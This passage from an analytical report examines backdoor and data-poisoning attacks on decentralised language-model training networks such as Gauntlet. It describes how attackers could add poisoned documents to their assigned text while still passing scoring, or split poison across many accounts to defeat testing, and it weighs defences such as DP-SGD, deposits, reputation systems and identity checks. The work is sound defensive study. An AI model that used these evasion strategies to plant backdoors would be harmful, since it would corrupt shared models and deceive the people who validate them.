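Both runs show that strangers can train a competent model together, but they don't measure resistance to poisoning. In the 2025 paper's simulations, the rating rose for a participant who used twice as much text as usual and dropped for one who fell several steps behind, but neither participant was trying to plant a backdoor.

If an update consistently improves the model more on its assigned text than on other text, the participant very probably trained on the assigned text. The participant may also have trained on other text, which Gauntlet allows by design because extra data from honest participants improves the model. Lidin and colleagues could only estimate that participants in the first run used 100 to 200 billion tokens in total. If validators don't know how much text a participant used, they can't know what was in it.

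In the larger run, each participant trained on about 11.8 million tokens per round (30 steps of 192 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long). The 250 documents that were enough for the backdoor in the experiment by Souly and colleagues contained about 420,000 tokens, or 3.6% of that amount. A participant could therefore train on the assigned text, add the poisoned documents and probably still pass. The backdoor might not survive, because participants send only 64 of every 4,096 values in an update and the network averages each update with many others, but the attacker can repeat the poisoning every round.

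The organisers of the larger run supplied the text themselves, in prepared files. They could therefore run embedding checks on all of it beforehand and publish hashes, as a conventional developer could. This would protect participants from poison in the supplied text, but it wouldn't stop a participant from adding their own. An activation check on the supplied text would also miss the attacker's examples, since they aren't in it.

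Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious behaviour may escape the scoring, and that a single bad update could do damage before the participant's score falls. They limit the damage by scaling every update to the same size or, in the larger run, relative to the median. Neither method changes the direction in which a poisoned update pushes the model.

Participants also have to trust the validators. In the 2025 version, the validator with the largest stake published the list of 15 participants whose updates counted. If that validator were dishonest, it could list its own accounts. Everyone can see the uploads, so other validators could repeat the tests and object, but by then the updates would already be in the model.

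In April 2026, Covenant AI, the team behind both runs, left Bittensor. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* reports that its founder accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of having much more control than the network's public image suggested, and that the team complained about suspended payments to its projects. Nobody had independently confirmed the accusations at the time.

Open training continues elsewhere. *Agora* (2026) describes a 40-day run in which 330 contributed computers, most with consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. The organisers also ran a few computers.

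### Defences in the survey

For poisoned data, Lui and colleagues list five defences, which are spectral filtering, dataset validation, curated sources, unlearning, and training methods that limit the effect of individual examples. For poisoned updates, they list anomaly detection, more robust averaging, and slashing (taking away a participant's stake).

They tried some of these on the clothing pictures with the small patch. MixUp trains the model on blends of two pictures and their labels. DP-SGD limits how much any single example can change the model in one step and adds random noise. The accuracy column shows results for 0.5% poison.

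| Defence | Attack success, 0.5% poison | Attack success, 5% poison | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 99.8% | 91.7% |
| Spectral filter | 95.8% | 99.9% | 91.4% |
| MixUp | 98.1% | 100% | 92.0% |
| DP-SGD | 51.3% | 98.0% | 84.5% |
| Spectral filter and DP-SGD | 87.0% | 98.9% | 88.3% |

The spectral filter removed 1% of the training data, so when 5% of the data was poisoned, it could have caught at most a fifth of the poison. When 0.5% was poisoned, the filter could have removed all of it but still barely affected the attack. DP-SGD was the only defence that made a large difference on its own, and it more than tripled the training time. This was a small simulation on one laptop, so it is weak evidence of how the defences would perform in a large network.

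The survey also covers proof of learning, in which a participant supplies evidence that they trained a model on a given dataset. In another of the survey's tests, proof of learning and three other methods detected every stolen model that a participant tried to pass off as their own work. However, an attacker who does train on poisoned data would pass such a test.

### One person with many accounts

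*A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) defines a Sybil attack as a malicious user creating several pseudonymous identities and using their combined effect on a system. According to *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026), the computer scientist John Douceur argued in 2002 that a distributed system can't prevent such attacks without a trusted authority or some scarce resource.

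False identities are a serious problem for segment testing, which retrains the model without one account's data. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor and 100 were too few. The table shows what happens as an attacker divides 500 poisoned documents among more accounts.

| Accounts | Poisoned documents in each | Left after removing one account | Accounts to remove to leave 100 or fewer |
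|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 250 | 250 | 2 |
| 5 | 100 | 400 | 4 |
| 50 | 10 | 490 | 40 |
| 500 | 1 | 499 | 400 |

If an attacker uses two or more accounts, each one appears harmless when tested alone, even if the defender knows the trigger. Testing every pair would detect an attacker who uses two accounts, but a network of 1,000 accounts has 499,500 pairs to test.

Poison that lowers accuracy also becomes harder to trace when an attacker splits it across accounts. If the poison lowers accuracy by five percentage points, is split evenly across 50 accounts, and each example does about the same damage, removing one account restores only 0.1 points. That is one more correct answer in a trusted set of 1,000, which could easily be chance.

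Some payment rules reward people for opening more accounts. Under the Shapley value, a popular way to divide money among data sellers, each seller receives the average amount their data adds across every order in which the sellers could join. Suppose two sellers have identical data worth $90 in total, so each receives $45. If one of them submits the same data again from a second account, each of the three accounts receives $30, and that seller earns $60.

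*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) shows that this incentive disappears when accounts are paid by leave-one-out value, which is the loss from removing one account. But in this example both sellers would be paid nothing, because either one's data is replaceable. The Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value, also resists copying. Another approach pays for data diversity, which makes exact copies worthless, but *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* notes that it doesn't deal with sellers who split or paraphrase their data.

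Gauntlet tries to make extra accounts unprofitable by paying in proportion to the square of the score, measured from the lowest score in the network. If ten graphics processors earn a score of 10 in one account, they count for 100, but if they earn 1 each in ten accounts, they count for only 10 in total. This should deter people who want money, but somebody who wants to plant a backdoor may accept lower pay for more places among the top 15. Five places would give them a third of the next update.

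### Deposits, reputation and identity checks

Requiring a deposit for each account makes it more expensive to run many accounts. At $100 per account, the attacker with 50 accounts has to lock up $5,000, but gets it back if nobody notices the poison. An honest newcomer also has to deposit $100 before earning anything, and can lose it if reviewers wrongly reject good work. If they reject 1% of good work and take the deposit each time, a contributor who submits 20 pieces of good work has an 18% chance of losing it at least once.

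A deposit per document would remove the advantage of splitting poisoned documents across accounts. At $1 each, 500 poisoned documents would require $500 in deposits however many accounts the attacker used. But an honest contributor with 10,000 documents would have to lock up $10,000.

Expensive hardware has a similar effect. Participants in the 72-billion-parameter run were each expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 graphics processors, so five accounts with separate hardware would need at least 40. This keeps out casual attackers, but it also excludes almost everyone else. Agora uses consumer graphics cards, which makes it easier to join and probably also makes it easier for one person to join with more than one account.

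Networks can also rely on reputation, which takes time rather than money to build. Fraction AI, a data network in the survey by Lui and colleagues, gives contributors with a good record priority and higher rewards, while those who do poor work lose reputation and can lose their stake. FLock.io lets people set training tasks only if they have a stake, a record of useful contributions or recognised expertise. Fifty new accounts start with no reputation, which slows an attacker down, but the network can't tell them apart from honest newcomers, who earn less as a result. An attacker can also submit good work for months before adding 250 poisoned documents, or steal an account that already has a good record. In July 2024, an attacker used a malicious package to exploit Bittensor's package system, a breach that Lui and colleagues discuss as a case of leaked private keys.

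Identity checks address the problem more directly. Sahara AI, a marketplace for models and datasets, verifies who its participants are. If every account belonged to a different, verified person, a defender could again remove everything one person had contributed and see what changed. Weaker checks only prove that a contributor controls an account on another service. In an earlier version of Vana's *Proof of Contribution*, contributors to a pool of Reddit data were asked to post a code in their Reddit profiles. This stops people from submitting a stranger's history, but not from using several Reddit accounts of their own.

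Verifying identities also reduces contributors' privacy. A network that pays for chat histories would hold records linking those conversations to legal names, and people without accepted documents couldn't take part. The network could let a separate organisation verify people and use a zero-knowledge proof to confirm only that each person has a single account. The network would then have to trust that organisation, and an attacker could still pay verified people to submit poisoned data.
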